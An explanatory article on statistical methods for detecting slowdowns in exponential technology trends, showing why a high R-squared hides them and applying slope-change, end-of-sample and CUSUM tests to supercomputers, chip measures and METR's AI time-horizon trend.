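The simplest check is to plot the residuals. If the forecaster fits a line to all 17 points, the first of the three slow readings is above it and the other two are 29% and 20% below it. Including the slow readings lowers that end of the line, which hides part of the shortfall. If the forecaster instead keeps the line fitted in year 13 and extends it, all three readings are below it, by 8%, 42% and 36%. Extending an old line is therefore a better check than refitting it every year.

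If growth is steady and the errors are independent, each new reading has about an even chance of being below the line. Three in a row will be below it by chance one time in eight, and five in a row one time in 32. But a forecaster who keeps checking for a run of five has about a one-in-four chance of seeing one within 20 years of steady growth. Errors in the line's slope make long runs more common. Counting also ignores how far below the line the points are.

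### Adding a term for the change in slope

A better method is to measure the bend directly, by adding one term to the straight line:

$$y = a + bt + d\,\max(0,\,t-c)$$

The new term is zero until year $c$ and then rises by 1 a year. The slope is $b$ before year $c$ and $b+d$ afterwards, so $d$ is negative if growth slows.

With $c=13$, least squares gives $b=0.399$ and $d=-0.178$, so the estimated growth rate fell from 0.40 to 0.22, which is close to the truth. The standard error of $d$ is 0.073, which gives a t-statistic of −2.46. If the trend were steady, a value at least this far from zero would occur only about 3% of the time, so the test detects the slowdown after three years by the usual 5% standard. The estimate of its size is still imprecise, with a 95% interval for $d$ from −0.33 (nearly a stall) to −0.02 (hardly any change).

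The next table gives the chance of detecting this slowdown as the number of slow years increases. The last column uses the stricter cut-off that applies when the forecaster doesn't know the date of the break. Its values are approximate.

| Slow years so far | Chance of detection, date known | Chance of detection, date unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | too recent to test |
| 2 | 37% | too recent to test |
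| 3 | 70% | 42% |
| 4 | 92% | 73% |
| 5 | 99% | 92% |

### If the forecaster doesn't know the date

Forecasters rarely know in advance when a slowdown will begin. In 1960 the economist Richard Quandt proposed testing every possible date and keeping the largest test statistic. The usual statistic is F, which for a single added term is the square of that term's t-statistic. In the example, F is largest, at 6.04, for year 13, when the slowdown actually begins.

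For one date chosen in advance, the 5% cut-off with 17 points is 4.60. But the forecaster has tried 11 dates, which gives random errors 11 chances to look like a bend, so the cut-off has to be higher to keep false alarms at 5%. Quandt didn't know how much higher, so few people used his test until Donald Andrews worked out the cut-offs in 1993. Zivot (2003), in *Lectures on Structural Change*, gives the large-sample values as 3.84 for a known date and 8.85 for an unknown one. A correction by Andrews (2003), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, puts the unknown-date value at 8.68. Both unknown-date values assume that the search leaves out the first and last 15% of dates. Leaving out only 5% at each end raises the cut-off to 9.71.

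An F of 6.04 is below the cut-off, so the test now misses the slowdown it detected when the date was known. Andrews's cut-offs assume data without a time trend, but a direct calculation for these 17 points gives a similar cut-off of about 8. By that calculation, a steady trend would produce a maximum F of 6.04 or more about 10% of the time.

A forecaster who picks the year where the chart seems to bend and tests only that year still has the same problem, because they have already searched all the dates by eye. The lower cut-off is valid only if the date comes from outside the data, for example from engineers' earlier prediction of when a technique would reach its limit.

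Guessing the wrong date for the change can also greatly reduce the F statistic. Zivot simulated 200 observations in which a slope tripled halfway through. F was 374 for the true date, 11 for a date a quarter of the way through, and 18 for a date three-quarters of the way through.

In small samples, even the stricter cut-offs can produce too many false alarms. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, tested a forecasting model for US economic growth on quarterly data from 1960 to 2011. The chance of getting a result that large without a break was 0.8% by the standard cut-offs, but 10.6% when he simulated data with no break. The date of the supposed break was also uncertain. One method gave a 90% interval of 1979 to 1982, and another gave 1981 to 2011.

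### Breaks near the end of the record

Leaving out the last 15% of dates is awkward for forecasters, who care most about recent changes. With 17 yearly readings, the latest break date the rule allows is year 13. With 40, a slowdown must last about six years before the search can include its true date. Hansen notes that these tests have little power to detect breaks near the end of the sample.

An older test by the economist Gregory Chow compares recent forecast errors with the earlier scatter around the fitted line. In the example, the forecaster fits a line to years 0 to 13 and forecasts the next three. Chow's statistic is 2.36, below the 5% cut-off of 3.49, so the test does not detect the slowdown. It does worse than the slope-change test because it measures errors of any kind, in either direction, instead of a steadily growing shortfall. It also requires independent, normally distributed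 errors.

Andrews (2003), in *End-of-Sample Instability Tests*, removes that requirement and allows the period of change to be as short as one observation. Hansen describes the steps, which for the last three years of the example are:

- Fit one line to the whole record and take the last three residuals.
- Calculate how much of their squared size a change in the level or slope would account for.
- Do the same for every earlier group of three consecutive readings, each time refitting the line to the earlier data without two of the three.
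- Count how many earlier groups give a result at least as large as the last one.

Four of the 12 earlier groups show at least as strong a sign of slowing as the last group, so the p-value is 4/12, or 0.33, which is no evidence of a slowdown. With only 12 groups for comparison, the p-value can't be below 0.05 unless the last group shows a stronger sign than all of them. The test is better suited to long records with frequent readings.

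### Adding up forecast errors

The CUSUM test, which Brown, Durbin and Evans published in 1975, tracks a running total of forecast errors. Each year the forecaster fits a line to the data so far, forecasts the next reading, divides the error by its expected size and adds this standardized error to the total. Positive and negative errors tend to cancel while the trend is steady, but after a slowdown the readings fall below the forecasts year after year, so the total drifts downward.

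In the example, the total falls from 2.6 in year 13 to −0.9 in year 16. The fall is in the right direction, but the total is still far inside the 5% limits, which are about ±11 in year 16. The method is weak here partly because the slow years first have to cancel the earlier positive total. The refitted line also adapts to the slowdown, which makes later errors smaller.

Groen, Kapetanios and Price (2009) report in *Multivariate methods for monitoring structural change* that CUSUM tests often miss breaks in simulations. The advantage of these tests is that they can detect many kinds of change and show them on a chart, without having to leave out recent dates. However, the chart doesn't identify the cause.

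### Checking again every year

All these tests have a 5% false-alarm rate only if the forecaster uses them once. If growth is steady and a forecaster uses a 5% test each year to check whether total growth since a fixed starting date is unusual, the chance of at least one false alarm is 19% within ten years and 25% within 20. Chu, White and Stinchcombe (1996) point out in *Monitoring Structural Change* that a false alarm is certain if the testing continues indefinitely.

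Chu and colleagues solve this by setting limits that widen over time, so that the chance of ever crossing them when there is no break is 5%. One of their two procedures is a version of CUSUM. A new total started after year 13 is −4.0 in year 16, inside the limits of about ±10.3. If growth stayed at the lower rate, the total would on average cross the limit in the sixth slow year. That is two or three years later than a single test would probably find the slowdown, because the limits must be wide enough to allow a check every year.

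Groen and colleagues suggest recovering some of the lost detection speed by monitoring several related series together, because a common slowdown will show in many of them at once. They tried this on British retail prices after 2001. They found no break in the overall inflation rate, but monitoring about 80 components indicated a possible one in 2005, though they say the evidence for it is not overwhelming even with hindsight. A forecaster could do the same with several measures of a technology, provided they share a likely cause of slowdown.

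Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Transformation Tracker* currently monitors the economy for an acceleration due to AI, rather than a slowdown. It follows 12 indicators, such as productivity growth and electricity generation, and updates the results monthly. For each indicator, the researchers fit a straight line to data up to 2019, allowing the residuals to be serially correlated. They then simulate many artificial histories, refit the line to each and simulate the years after 2019. This accounts for both random shocks and uncertainty about the line. A reading at or above the 95th percentile of the simulations counts as strong evidence, and one between the 80th and 95th as mild evidence.

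In July 2026, two indicators showed strong evidence, four mild evidence and six neutral evidence. But the simulations are centred on each indicator's fitted level in 2010, not on a continuation of its trend. An indicator that keeps rising at its old rate can therefore show strong evidence, as both of the strong indicators did. The researchers chose this baseline because they count a continuing trend as evidence. A test for a slowdown should instead centre the simulations on the extended trend and use limits that allow for repeated checks, because fixed percentiles will eventually produce false alarms.

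### Comparing models

A forecaster can also ask whether a broken trend describes the data better than a straight line. AIC and BIC, the scores that penalize extra parameters, are common ways to decide:

$$\mathrm{AIC} = n\ln(E/n) + 2p, \qquad \mathrm{BIC} = n\ln(E/n) + p\ln n$$

Here $E$ is the sum of squared residuals, $n$ is the number of points and $p$ is the number of parameters. Lower scores are better. In the example, the broken trend reduces $E$ from 0.752 to 0.525, which lowers the first term by 6.1. Its two extra parameters, the change in slope and the date of the break, add 4 to AIC and 5.7 to BIC. Its score is therefore lower by 2.1 on AIC but by only 0.4 on BIC. With a common small-sample correction to AIC, the unbroken trend has the lower score.

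BIC and AIC don't control the rate of false alarms. With 17 points, BIC would choose a broken trend for about one steady series in eight, and AIC for roughly one in five. *A Quasi-Bayesian Analysis of Structural Breaks* (Li, 2004), a study of Chinese output, also found that a related criterion is valid only among models whose residuals are well behaved. A forecaster should therefore check the residuals for serial correlation before comparing scores.

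Out-of-sample error is a more direct test. One way to measure it is an expanding-window test, a form of hindcasting in which the forecaster adds each actual reading to the data before forecasting the next. Farmer and Lafond prefer this kind of test because it measures predictive power instead of fit, which matters most when the model is only an approximation. They also cite studies that found that error ranges based on residuals are too narrow.

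The next table gives the typical one-year error (root mean square, in natural logs) for three ways of forecasting the invented series.

| Forecast | Years 8–13 | Years 14–16 |
|---|---|---|
| Line through all readings so far | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Line through the last five readings | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Last reading plus average growth so far | 0.36 | 0.28 |

The line through all the data forecasts best while growth is steady, but after growth slows the ranking reverses, and that line keeps predicting a return to the old trend. This comparison is useful because it shows which forecast a planner should have used. However, the last column is based on only three errors, and the year 15 error is the largest for every method.

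Here are the results of all the methods in year 16:

| Method | Result | Detects the slowdown? |
|---|---|---|
| R-squared | 0.987, as in year 13 | No |
| Points below the line from year 13 | Last three | Weak sign |
| Slope change, date known | p-value of 0.03 | Yes |
| Slope change, date unknown | F of 6.0, cut-off 8.7 | No |
| Chow's forecast test | 2.4, cut-off 3.5 | No |
| Andrews's end-of-sample test | p-value of 0.33 | No |
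| CUSUM | −0.9, limits ±11 | No |
| Monitoring from year 13 | −4.0, limits ±10.3 | No |
| AIC | Broken trend by 2.1 | Weak sign |
| BIC | Broken trend by 0.4 | Undecided |
| Out-of-sample error | Ranking reverses | Weak sign |

Only the test that uses the true date of the slowdown clearly detects it. These results come from one series, and different random errors would change some of them, but knowing the date would help with other series too.

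### Detection delay in a random walk

The invented series has independent errors around a fixed line, which makes a slowdown easier to detect. If the errors were permanent shocks, a forecaster who knew the date of the slowdown would need about five and a half years, rather than about two and a half, for an even chance of detecting it.

Farmer and Lafond's formula for forecast errors can be used to calculate this delay for any random walk with drift. Suppose growth has been 0.35 a year in natural logs, a doubling about every two years, and the forecaster has 20 yearly changes from before the slowdown. At this rate, Farmer and Lafond's relationship between a technology's speed of improvement and its volatility gives yearly shocks with a standard deviation $K$ of 0.286.

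If growth drops by $\Delta$ a year, the measure will on average be $\Delta\tau$ below its forecast after $\tau$ years. A two-sided 5% test detects this when the shortfall exceeds 1.96 standard deviations of the forecast error:

$$\Delta\tau > 1.96\,K\sqrt{\tau+\frac{\tau^2}{m}}$$

Here $m$ is the number of past yearly changes. Squaring both sides and solving for $\tau$ gives the detection delay:

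$$\tau = \frac{1.96^2K^2}{\Delta^2 - 1.96^2K^2/m}$$

With $K=0.286$ and $m=20$, the numerator is 0.314 and the last term is 0.0157.

- In a full stall, $\Delta$ is 0.35 and $\Delta^2$ is 0.1225, so the delay is 0.314/0.1068, or about 3 years.
- If growth halves, $\Delta$ is 0.175 and $\Delta^2$ is 0.0306, so the delay is 0.314/0.0149, or about 21 years.

A halving takes seven times as long to detect as a stall because the forecaster knows the old growth rate only roughly. The error from this uncertainty grows in proportion to time, just as the shortfall does, so if growth falls by less than 0.125 a year, or about 36%, the average shortfall never reaches the cut-off. Even if the forecaster knew the old growth rate exactly, detecting a halving would take about ten years.

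These delays are also optimistic, because they are the times when the average shortfall reaches the cut-off, and the chance of detection by then is only about one half. The next table changes one part of the calculation at a time.

| Calculation | Full stall | Halving |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 2.9 years | 21 years |
| One-sided test, for slowdowns only | 2.0 years | 11 years |
| Allowing for error in the estimate of $K$ | 3.4 years | 28 years |
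| With Farmer and Lafond's correction for autocorrelation | 5.7 years | about 400 years |
| An 80% chance of detection instead of 50% | 7.1 years | never |

The calculation also assumes that the slowdown is abrupt, that the forecaster knows when it began and tests only once, and that volatility stays the same. A gradual slowdown or repeated checks would lengthen the delay.

The delay varies greatly between technologies. With Farmer and Lafond's figures for transistors and 37 yearly changes, the same formula gives a delay of about 11 months for a stall and four years for a halving. For solar panels, a stall takes about 12 years to detect, and the average shortfall from a halving never reaches the cut-off.

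All this depends on whether shocks fade, which is rarely clear from a short record. Perron and Yabu (2007), in *Testing for Shifts in Trend with an Integrated or Stationary Noise Component*, developed a test for a change in trend that doesn't require the forecaster to decide this first.

Economists have had similar trouble detecting changes in productivity growth. van Norden (2010), in *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth*, applied Andrews's end-of-sample test to Canadian output per worker, which had grown by an average of 1.4% a year. In his simulations, the test detected a lasting change of 0.7 percentage points within five years about half the time. It detected a change of 1.4 points within two years slightly more than half the time.

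van Norden then repeated the test on the figures as they stood in each quarter from 1990 to 2009. Signs of a break often appeared during recessions and then vanished. One around 2001 disappeared at the start of 2002, and another in 2006 disappeared within a year. Some vanished because statisticians revised the data, which the delay formula also ignores. In the United States, productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, but van Norden cites a finding that the evidence for a break wasn't statistically significant until the late 1990s.

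### How often an alarm is right

Even a good test can give more false alarms than true ones if slowdowns are rare. Suppose a trend has a 5% chance of stalling in any year, and a yearly test detects 80% of stalls and gives a false alarm for 5% of healthy trends. Among 1,000 trends in one year:

- 50 stall, and the test detects 40 of them.
- 950 don't stall, and the test gives a false alarm for about 48 of them.

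Of the 88 or so alarms, 40 are right, so an alarm raises the chance of a stall from 5% to about 46%. A trend that sets off the alarm is still slightly more likely to be healthy than to have stalled. If there is no alarm, the chance of a stall falls to about 1%.

A test is unlikely to detect 80% of stalls within a year, though. In the random walk with growth of 0.35, a one-sided 5% test detects about a third of stalls after one year, so an alarm would be right about 26% of the time. Waiting longer for a stronger signal makes alarms more reliable. If a test detected 80% of stalls with a false-alarm rate of 1%, an alarm would be right 81% of the time.

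The result also depends on the assumed 5% chance of a stall. If only 1% of trends stalled each year, an alarm from the original test would be right 14% of the time. The test doesn't provide this base rate, so the forecaster has to estimate it from how often other technologies have levelled off.

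## What did fit quality show in technologies that slowed down?

*Moore's Law*, an early 2014 project by Domaille, Hughes and colleagues at Plymouth University, used R-squared to check whether progress in supercomputers was slowing. It fitted a log-linear trend to the three fastest machines on the TOP500 lists from 1993 to 2013. TOP500 ranks the world's 500 fastest supercomputers twice a year by how quickly they solve a large system of linear equations. The fit had an R-squared of 0.9796 and a doubling time of 12.96 months. Domaille and colleagues reasoned that a serious slowdown would produce a weak R-squared, so their high value gave "no indication (yet)" of one. But the growth rate of the list's total performance had roughly halved in June 2013.

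Few studies of technologies that slowed report the R-squared of a straight line fitted to the whole record, so most of those values have to be calculated. In the tables below, a dagger (†) marks each value calculated from published figures.

### Supercomputers after 2013

The list measures speed in flop/s, or arithmetic operations per second. A teraflop/s (Tflop/s) is $10^{12}$ flop/s, a petaflop/s (Pflop/s) is $10^{15}$, and an exaflop/s (Eflop/s) is $10^{18}$.

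Erich Strohmaier, an editor of the TOP500 list, told Data Center Knowledge that the list's total performance grew by about 80% a year until June 2013 and by about 40% a year afterwards. The total rose from 250 Pflop/s in November 2013 (HPCwire, *Why the TOP500 Standstill Won’t Last Forever*, 2014) to 19.57 Eflop/s in November 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, 2026), which is also 40% a year. At 80% a year, it would have reached about 520 Eflop/s, 27 times the actual total.

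| Series | Start of slowdown | Growth per year before | Growth per year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowest machine (No. 500) | 2008 | 90% | 55% to 2015, then 28%† |
| Total of all 500 machines | 2013 | 80% | 40% |
| Fastest machine (No. 1) | about 2013 | 87%† | 38%† |

Performance growth slowed for the slowest machine on the TOP500 list of supercomputers five years before it slowed for the list's total. The Next Platform (2019) reports Strohmaier's explanation, which starts with the end of Dennard scaling in the mid-2000s. Until then, smaller transistors had used proportionally less power, so chipmakers could raise clock speeds without overheating the chip. Once new chips offered smaller gains, commercial buyers, who own most of the machines near the bottom of the list, bought less. Government laboratories, which own most of the largest machines, instead saved for an extra year or two and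 bought bigger ones, which kept the total on its old trend until 2013.

Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues (2015), in *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing*, traced the slowdown to slower growth in the size of the machines. Performance per processor grew by a steady 45% a year, while the number of processors per machine grew by 29% a year until 2008 and only 7% a year after that. Multiplying 1.45 by 1.07 gives 1.55, which matches the growth they found for the slowest machine after 2008. The two explanations are compatible if buyers added processors more slowly because each one had become a worse deal, but the steady 45% is hard to reconcile with any explanation in which chips improved more slowly. Feldman (2017), in *TOP500 Meanderings*, wrote that there was no definitive cause and also pointed to the cost of electricity.

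### When people noticed

The list's editors noticed fairly quickly. The total rose by only about 10% between November 2013 and June 2014, whereas the old trend implied 34%. In November 2014, 17 months after the break, HPCwire reported a "noticeable slowdown" in the total. A year later, Strohmaier and colleagues fitted separate exponentials before and after the break for both the slowest machine and the average. TOP500's *Highlights* (2015) described the slowest machine as having lagged behind its old trend for six years.

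They could do this because the total and the No. 500 speed are much smoother than the records of most technologies. A single new machine has little effect on the 500th-fastest speed. Domaille and colleagues noticed that the three fastest machines improve in steps, with several years of little change between jumps. When they wrote, only one list had come out since the break in the total, so no method could have found that slowdown in their data. But they were wrong to treat a high R-squared as evidence against a slowdown.

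Other readers of the chart took longer to notice the slowdown. In April 2019, almost six years after the break, KTH's *Top500 list a brief introduction* still described performance as roughly following a straight line on a log scale, and on that basis expressed hope for a 1 Eflop/s machine around 2021. *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025) used the same kind of chart, with six more years of data that made the bend easier to see, and found a clear break in 2013 followed by slower exponential growth.

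### Extending the line

The fit from Domaille and colleagues has the equation

$$\ln R_{\max} = 0.05349\,x + 3.439,$$

where $R_{\max}$ is a machine's measured speed. The paper gives the units as Tflop/s, but the numbers only make sense if speed is in Gflop/s (thousandths of a Tflop/s) and $x$ is in months from June 1993. Extending the line gives the values in the next table. It compares them with the fastest machine on each November list, with most of the speeds from *Fastest supercomputer by year*. The comparison favours the line, which represents a typical machine in the top three.

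| November list | Line's value (Pflop/s)† | Fastest machine (Pflop/s) | Line divided by actual† |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 15 | 34 | 0.5 |
| 2015 | 55 | 34 | 1.6 |
| 2018 | 379 | 144 | 2.6 |
| 2020 | 1,370 | 442 | 3.1 |
| 2022 | 4,940 | 1,102 | 4.5 |
| 2026 | 64,400 | 2,198 | 29 |

By November 2026, a single top-three machine on the trend line would have been more than three times as fast as all 500 actual machines combined. The actual top three were then about as fast as the trend line had projected for spring 2021.

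The slowdown looked milder when measured by milestones. insideHPC's *Benchmarks Schmenchmarks Big Iron Data and the November 2015 TOP500* (2015) notes that the fastest machine took 12 years to go from 1 Tflop/s to 1 Pflop/s, which it reached in 2008. The next thousandfold increase took 14 years, only two years longer, because five years of rapid growth before 2013 had already covered much of the distance. The industry had long aimed for 2018, and extending the trend line gives 2020, so a machine arriving in 2022 could look like an ordinary delay.

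### What R-squared showed

If noise-free data grew by 80% a year until mid-2013 and 40% a year after that, R-squared would be 0.997 for 1993–2018 and 0.986 for 1993–2026. Real data also have scatter. For the top three machines, the R-squared of 0.9796 implies a typical residual of about 0.55 in natural logs, or a factor of 1.7. The next table keeps that scatter and assumes that their growth fell from the fitted 90% a year to 40%.

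| Record from 1993 to | R-squared, growth continues† | R-squared, growth slows in 2013† |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| 2018 | 0.987 | 0.982 |
| 2020 | 0.989 | 0.980 |
| 2026 | 0.992 | 0.972 |

The expected R-squared for a repeat of the Plymouth test five years after the break is therefore slightly higher than before. Even after 13 years of slower growth, the expected value is 0.972, which is still a strong fit.

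The actual speeds of the fastest machine give a similar result. A line fitted to the November lists for 1993–2002 and 2013–2026 has an R-squared of 0.989, though including the ten years in between would probably lower it slightly. Yet the fastest machine of 2026 is almost four times slower than the line implies. As in the invented examples, the slowdown is visible in the last residual but not in R-squared.

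### A slower list in 2026

The combined performance of the TOP500 supercomputers grew by 31% in the year to November 2026. Most of that growth came in the first half of the period, when the total rose from 14.99 to 18.73 Eflop/s, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). It rose by only 4.4% in the second half. The November list had 27 new machines, the fewest ever, and the top ten did not change (TOP500, 2026).

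This could be the start of another slowdown, or the list may be missing the growth. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports the editors' view that technology isn't improving more slowly, but that AI companies are buying up the chips and memory that supercomputers need. ITPro also cites an Epoch AI estimate from February 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year, and few of those chips go into machines on the list. Better statistics on the list's own figures couldn't resolve this, because a forecaster has to know what the list leaves out.

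### Clock speed, memory and hard drives

In *How to Create a Mind*, the futurist Ray Kurzweil wrote that the basic measures of information technology follow "amazingly precise exponential trajectories". In *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber checked several such measures and found that many had stopped following their exponential trajectories.

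Processor clock speed, the number of steps a chip takes per second, is the clearest case. It rose from about 5 million in 1981 to about 3.5 billion in the early 2000s, roughly 35% a year. Muehlhauser and Rieber date the end of exponential growth to 2004, and speeds have risen little since. A 2005 chart by Kurzweil had projected the trend to 2016 using an industry forecast from 2002, two years before the trend broke. Actual speeds fell far short.

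Progress in memory chips slowed in stages. According to a textbook that Muehlhauser and Rieber quote, the capacity of a new DRAM chip quadrupled every three years for two decades, then doubled every two years from 1998, and doubled only once between 2006 and 2010. The cost of SRAM, a faster kind of memory, fell steeply in the 1980s and more slowly after 1990.

The cost of storing a gigabyte on a hard drive fell exponentially for about 30 years, until floods in Thailand destroyed several factories in October 2011. Prices rose for a while and were still comparatively flat when Muehlhauser and Rieber wrote. A forecaster would have known the date of the possible break from the news, so they could have used the more sensitive test for a change in slope at a known date.

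Muehlhauser and Rieber judged the trends from charts and give no R-squared values. The next table uses idealised, noise-free versions of the three best-documented series, so the R-squared values of the real data would be lower.

| Measure | Growth per year† | Record | R-squared† |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock speed | 35%, then 0% | 1981–2009 | 0.985 |
| Clock speed | 35%, then 0% | 1981–2014 | 0.94 |
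| DRAM chip capacity | 59%, then 41%, then 19% | 1978–2010 | 0.993 |
| Hard drive capacity per dollar | Steady for 30 years, then 0% for two | 32 years | 0.999 |

R-squared drops most for clock speed because, by 2014, clock speed had been flat for almost a third of the record. Its R-squared of 0.94 is still as high as the one Triulzi and Magee report for solar panels. In the DRAM series, growth slowed to a third of its original rate in the final years, but R-squared drops by only 0.007.

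Clock speed also shows why the choice of measure matters. Chipmakers responded to the heat problem by putting several processors, or cores, on each chip, and the number of transistors per chip kept growing exponentially. Muehlhauser and Rieber concluded that computations per dollar, which most buyers care about most, were also still growing exponentially.

### The cost of computation

Coyle and Hampton (2023) studied that last question more closely in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*. Productivity growth in many countries had slowed from the mid-2000s, and they wanted to know whether slower progress in computing was the cause. They matched chips' inflation-adjusted prices to their performance on the SPEC benchmarks, a standard set of tests based on real programs. SPEC scores whole-number and decimal ("floating-point") arithmetic separately. For each, a "speed" score measures the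 time to finish one task, and a "rate" score measures how much work the chip does when running many tasks at once.

Coyle and Hampton then fitted a trend with two bends to the base-10 logarithm of cost, letting the slope change in 2005 and again in 2015. They fixed both dates before fitting. They chose 2005 because Dennard scaling ended at about that time, and 2015 because it divided the record into periods of similar length. The method can therefore show that costs fell more slowly after 2015 than before, but not that the change came in 2015.

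Their tables give 100 times the slope of the base-10 logarithm as a percentage, which understates the actual falls. A value of 25.4, for example, means cost fell by 44% a year. The next table converts the slopes to ordinary percentages. Its R-squared values are for the bent line.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in cost, 2000–2005† | 2005–2015† | 2015–2022† | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-number, rate | 44% | 22% | 11% | 0.839 |
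| Floating-point, rate | 45% | 21% | 9% | 0.815 |
| Floating-point, speed | 30% | 17% | 15% rise | 0.641 |
| Whole-number, speed | 22% | 13% | 5% | 0.456 |

Of the four benchmarks, the one with the lowest R-squared is the only one without a statistically significant slowdown at either date, so anyone using low R-squared to find a slowdown would have picked the wrong series. The two with the highest R-squared had significant slowdowns at both dates. R-squared is low for the speed scores mainly because chips of the same age vary a lot in cost per unit of speed.

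If the data were evenly spaced, replacing the bent line with a straight one would lower the R-squared for the whole-number rate score only slightly, from 0.84 to about 0.78. Yet the yearly fall in cost in that series had slowed from 44% to 11%. Without the bent line for comparison, 0.78 would look like the result of ordinary scatter.

The date of the slowdown is less clear than the abstract suggests. According to the abstract, the decline in cost has slowed since the mid-2010s "but not earlier", yet the paper's own results for ordinary processors show a large slowdown after 2005. Averaged over the four benchmarks, cost fell by 36% a year before 2005, 19% a year in the next decade and 3% a year after 2015. However, the abstract's claim fits the raw performance of chips running many tasks at once, which improved at about the same pace until around 2015.

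Coyle and Hampton also added GPUs. The cost of computing on them fell by 28% a year until 2015 and 17% a year afterwards. Because they had no data on how much people used each kind of chip, they tried several assumptions. If the GPU share started at 1% in 2006 and grew by 30% a year, the combined cost fell by 36% a year before 2005, 19% until 2015 and 17% after that. Under that assumption, almost all the slowing came around 2005. The productivity slowdown began at the same time, which weakens their case for looking elsewhere for its cause. The result also conflicts with Muehlhauser and Rieber's conclusion that computations per dollar had stayed on trend, although they measured performance differently and judged the trend by eye.

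### AI training compute

In 2018, OpenAI estimated that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5-fold a year. In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues studied a larger set of models and found a doubling time of about six months, or fourfold growth a year. A forecaster who extended OpenAI's trend for five years would expect about 200 times as much computing power as one who used the later estimate.

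Part of the gap probably comes from a difference in method. OpenAI's trend followed a small number of exceptionally large runs, so a few early or late outliers can change its slope considerably. The later estimate covers more models and a longer period. Coyle and Hampton even cite it as evidence that growth in the computing needs of recent large models had been accelerating. To find out how much growth slowed, a forecaster would have to choose models by the same rule in both periods and compare the slopes.

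### How often progress stops

Slowdowns are common outside computing too. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) collects 11 long data series, from the fuel efficiency of tractors to the energy of particle accelerators. They contain 23 periods of progress, which lasted 20 years on average, and 18 plateaus, which lasted 21. Some of the plateaus:

| Measure | Start of plateau | Length (years) |
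|---|---|---|
| Land speed record | 1909 | 12 |
| Longest bridge span | 1937 | 45 |
| Fuel efficiency of tractors | 1940 | at least 30 |
| Tallest structure | 1963 | 46 |
| Highest crewed flight | 1970 | at least 53 |
| Brightest artificial light | 1976 | 19 |
| Highest superconducting temperature | 1988 | 27 |

AI Impacts did no statistical analysis and identified the plateaus by eye. Two of the 18 plateaus, both for particle accelerators, are periods when progress slowed but didn't stop. The average length is also too low, because several plateaus were still continuing when the data ended.

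The brightest artificial light is the most striking case. Lasers raised the record ten-billion-fold in 16 years, and then no one broke it for 19 years. Eight of the 11 series consist of records, so R-squared calculated from the record-breakers alone would not have changed during any complete plateau.

About two-thirds of the plateaus ended with renewed progress, often after a new design replaced the old one, as Singh and colleagues would expect. But progress can take decades to resume. A planner in 1963 who correctly expected a taller structure would have waited 46 years for it.

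The collection also has eighteen plateaus in about 460 years of progress, which gives a rough base rate of one every 26 years, or a chance of about 4% a year. This is close to the 5% assumed in the earlier calculation of how often an alarm is right. But the true rate for technology in general is probably lower, because AI Impacts was collecting examples of progress that stopped. Some of its series also come from a project on sudden jumps in technology, and a measure that improves in jumps may be more likely to have long flat stretches between them. However, the count leaves out pauses shorter than about five years, which would not have been visible.

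The computing cases have the same bias. People wrote about supercomputers, clock speed and the cost of computation because growth had slowed, or because they suspected it had. These cases can show that R-squared stays high through a real slowdown and how far a forecast then misses, but not how often a test gives a false alarm. Estimating the false alarm rate would require a sample chosen without knowing how each trend turned out, with every test run on the data available at the time.

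## What does fit quality say about recent AI progress?

The best-known log-linear fit in AI is in METR's chart of time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's straight line has an R-squared of at least 0.96, and forecasters have extended it to predict when AI will be able to do a month's work on its own. Critics argue that an S-shaped curve fits the same points and is already levelling off.

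### How METR fits its trend

METR assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They range from one-step questions that take a person a few seconds to programming projects of up to 30 hours. Skilled professionals made over 800 timed attempts at the tasks, and METR's researchers estimated how long 21 of the tasks would take a person. Each AI model then tried each task about eight times.

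METR turns these results into a trend in two steps. It first fits a curve to each model's success rate:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h-\ln t)}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the model's time horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t=h$, the exponent is zero and $p$ is 0.5. With a $\beta$ of 1, a model would complete two-thirds of the tasks half as long as its horizon and one-third of the tasks twice as long. (This S-shaped curve describes success on tasks of different lengths, not growth over time.)

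METR then fits a least-squares line to the logarithm of the horizon against each model's release date. The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. The fitted line has a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

METR considered curves with more parameters, including a logistic curve. It decided against them because a two-parameter curve already fitted the 12 frontier models so well that extra parameters would probably fit noise. It added that the start of a logistic curve looks very similar to an exponential, so without signs of levelling off it is "essentially impossible to predict when or if it will plateau".

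With 12 data points, it is sensible to be cautious about adding parameters. The R-squared adds less to the argument, because a rise of more than 3,000-fold almost guarantees a high value. METR didn't treat R-squared as evidence that the trend would last. Its forecast for a one-month horizon has an 80% interval about two years wide, but METR warns that the interval leaves out possible future changes in the trend, which account for a large part of the forecast's uncertainty.

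### A change of slope behind a high R-squared

The first sign that the trend was changing was the residual for o3, whose horizon was further above the trend line than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006). METR took this as a hint that growth had sped up in 2024, but it had measured only seven frontier models since then and couldn't rule out noise.

In January 2026, METR (2026) recalculated the horizons with a revised set of tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1.

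| Models released | Task suite | Doubling time (days) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | Original | 207 | 3.4-fold |
| Since 2023 | Original | 165 | 4.6-fold |
| Since 2019 | Revised | 196 | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | Revised | 131 | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | Revised | 89 | 17-fold |

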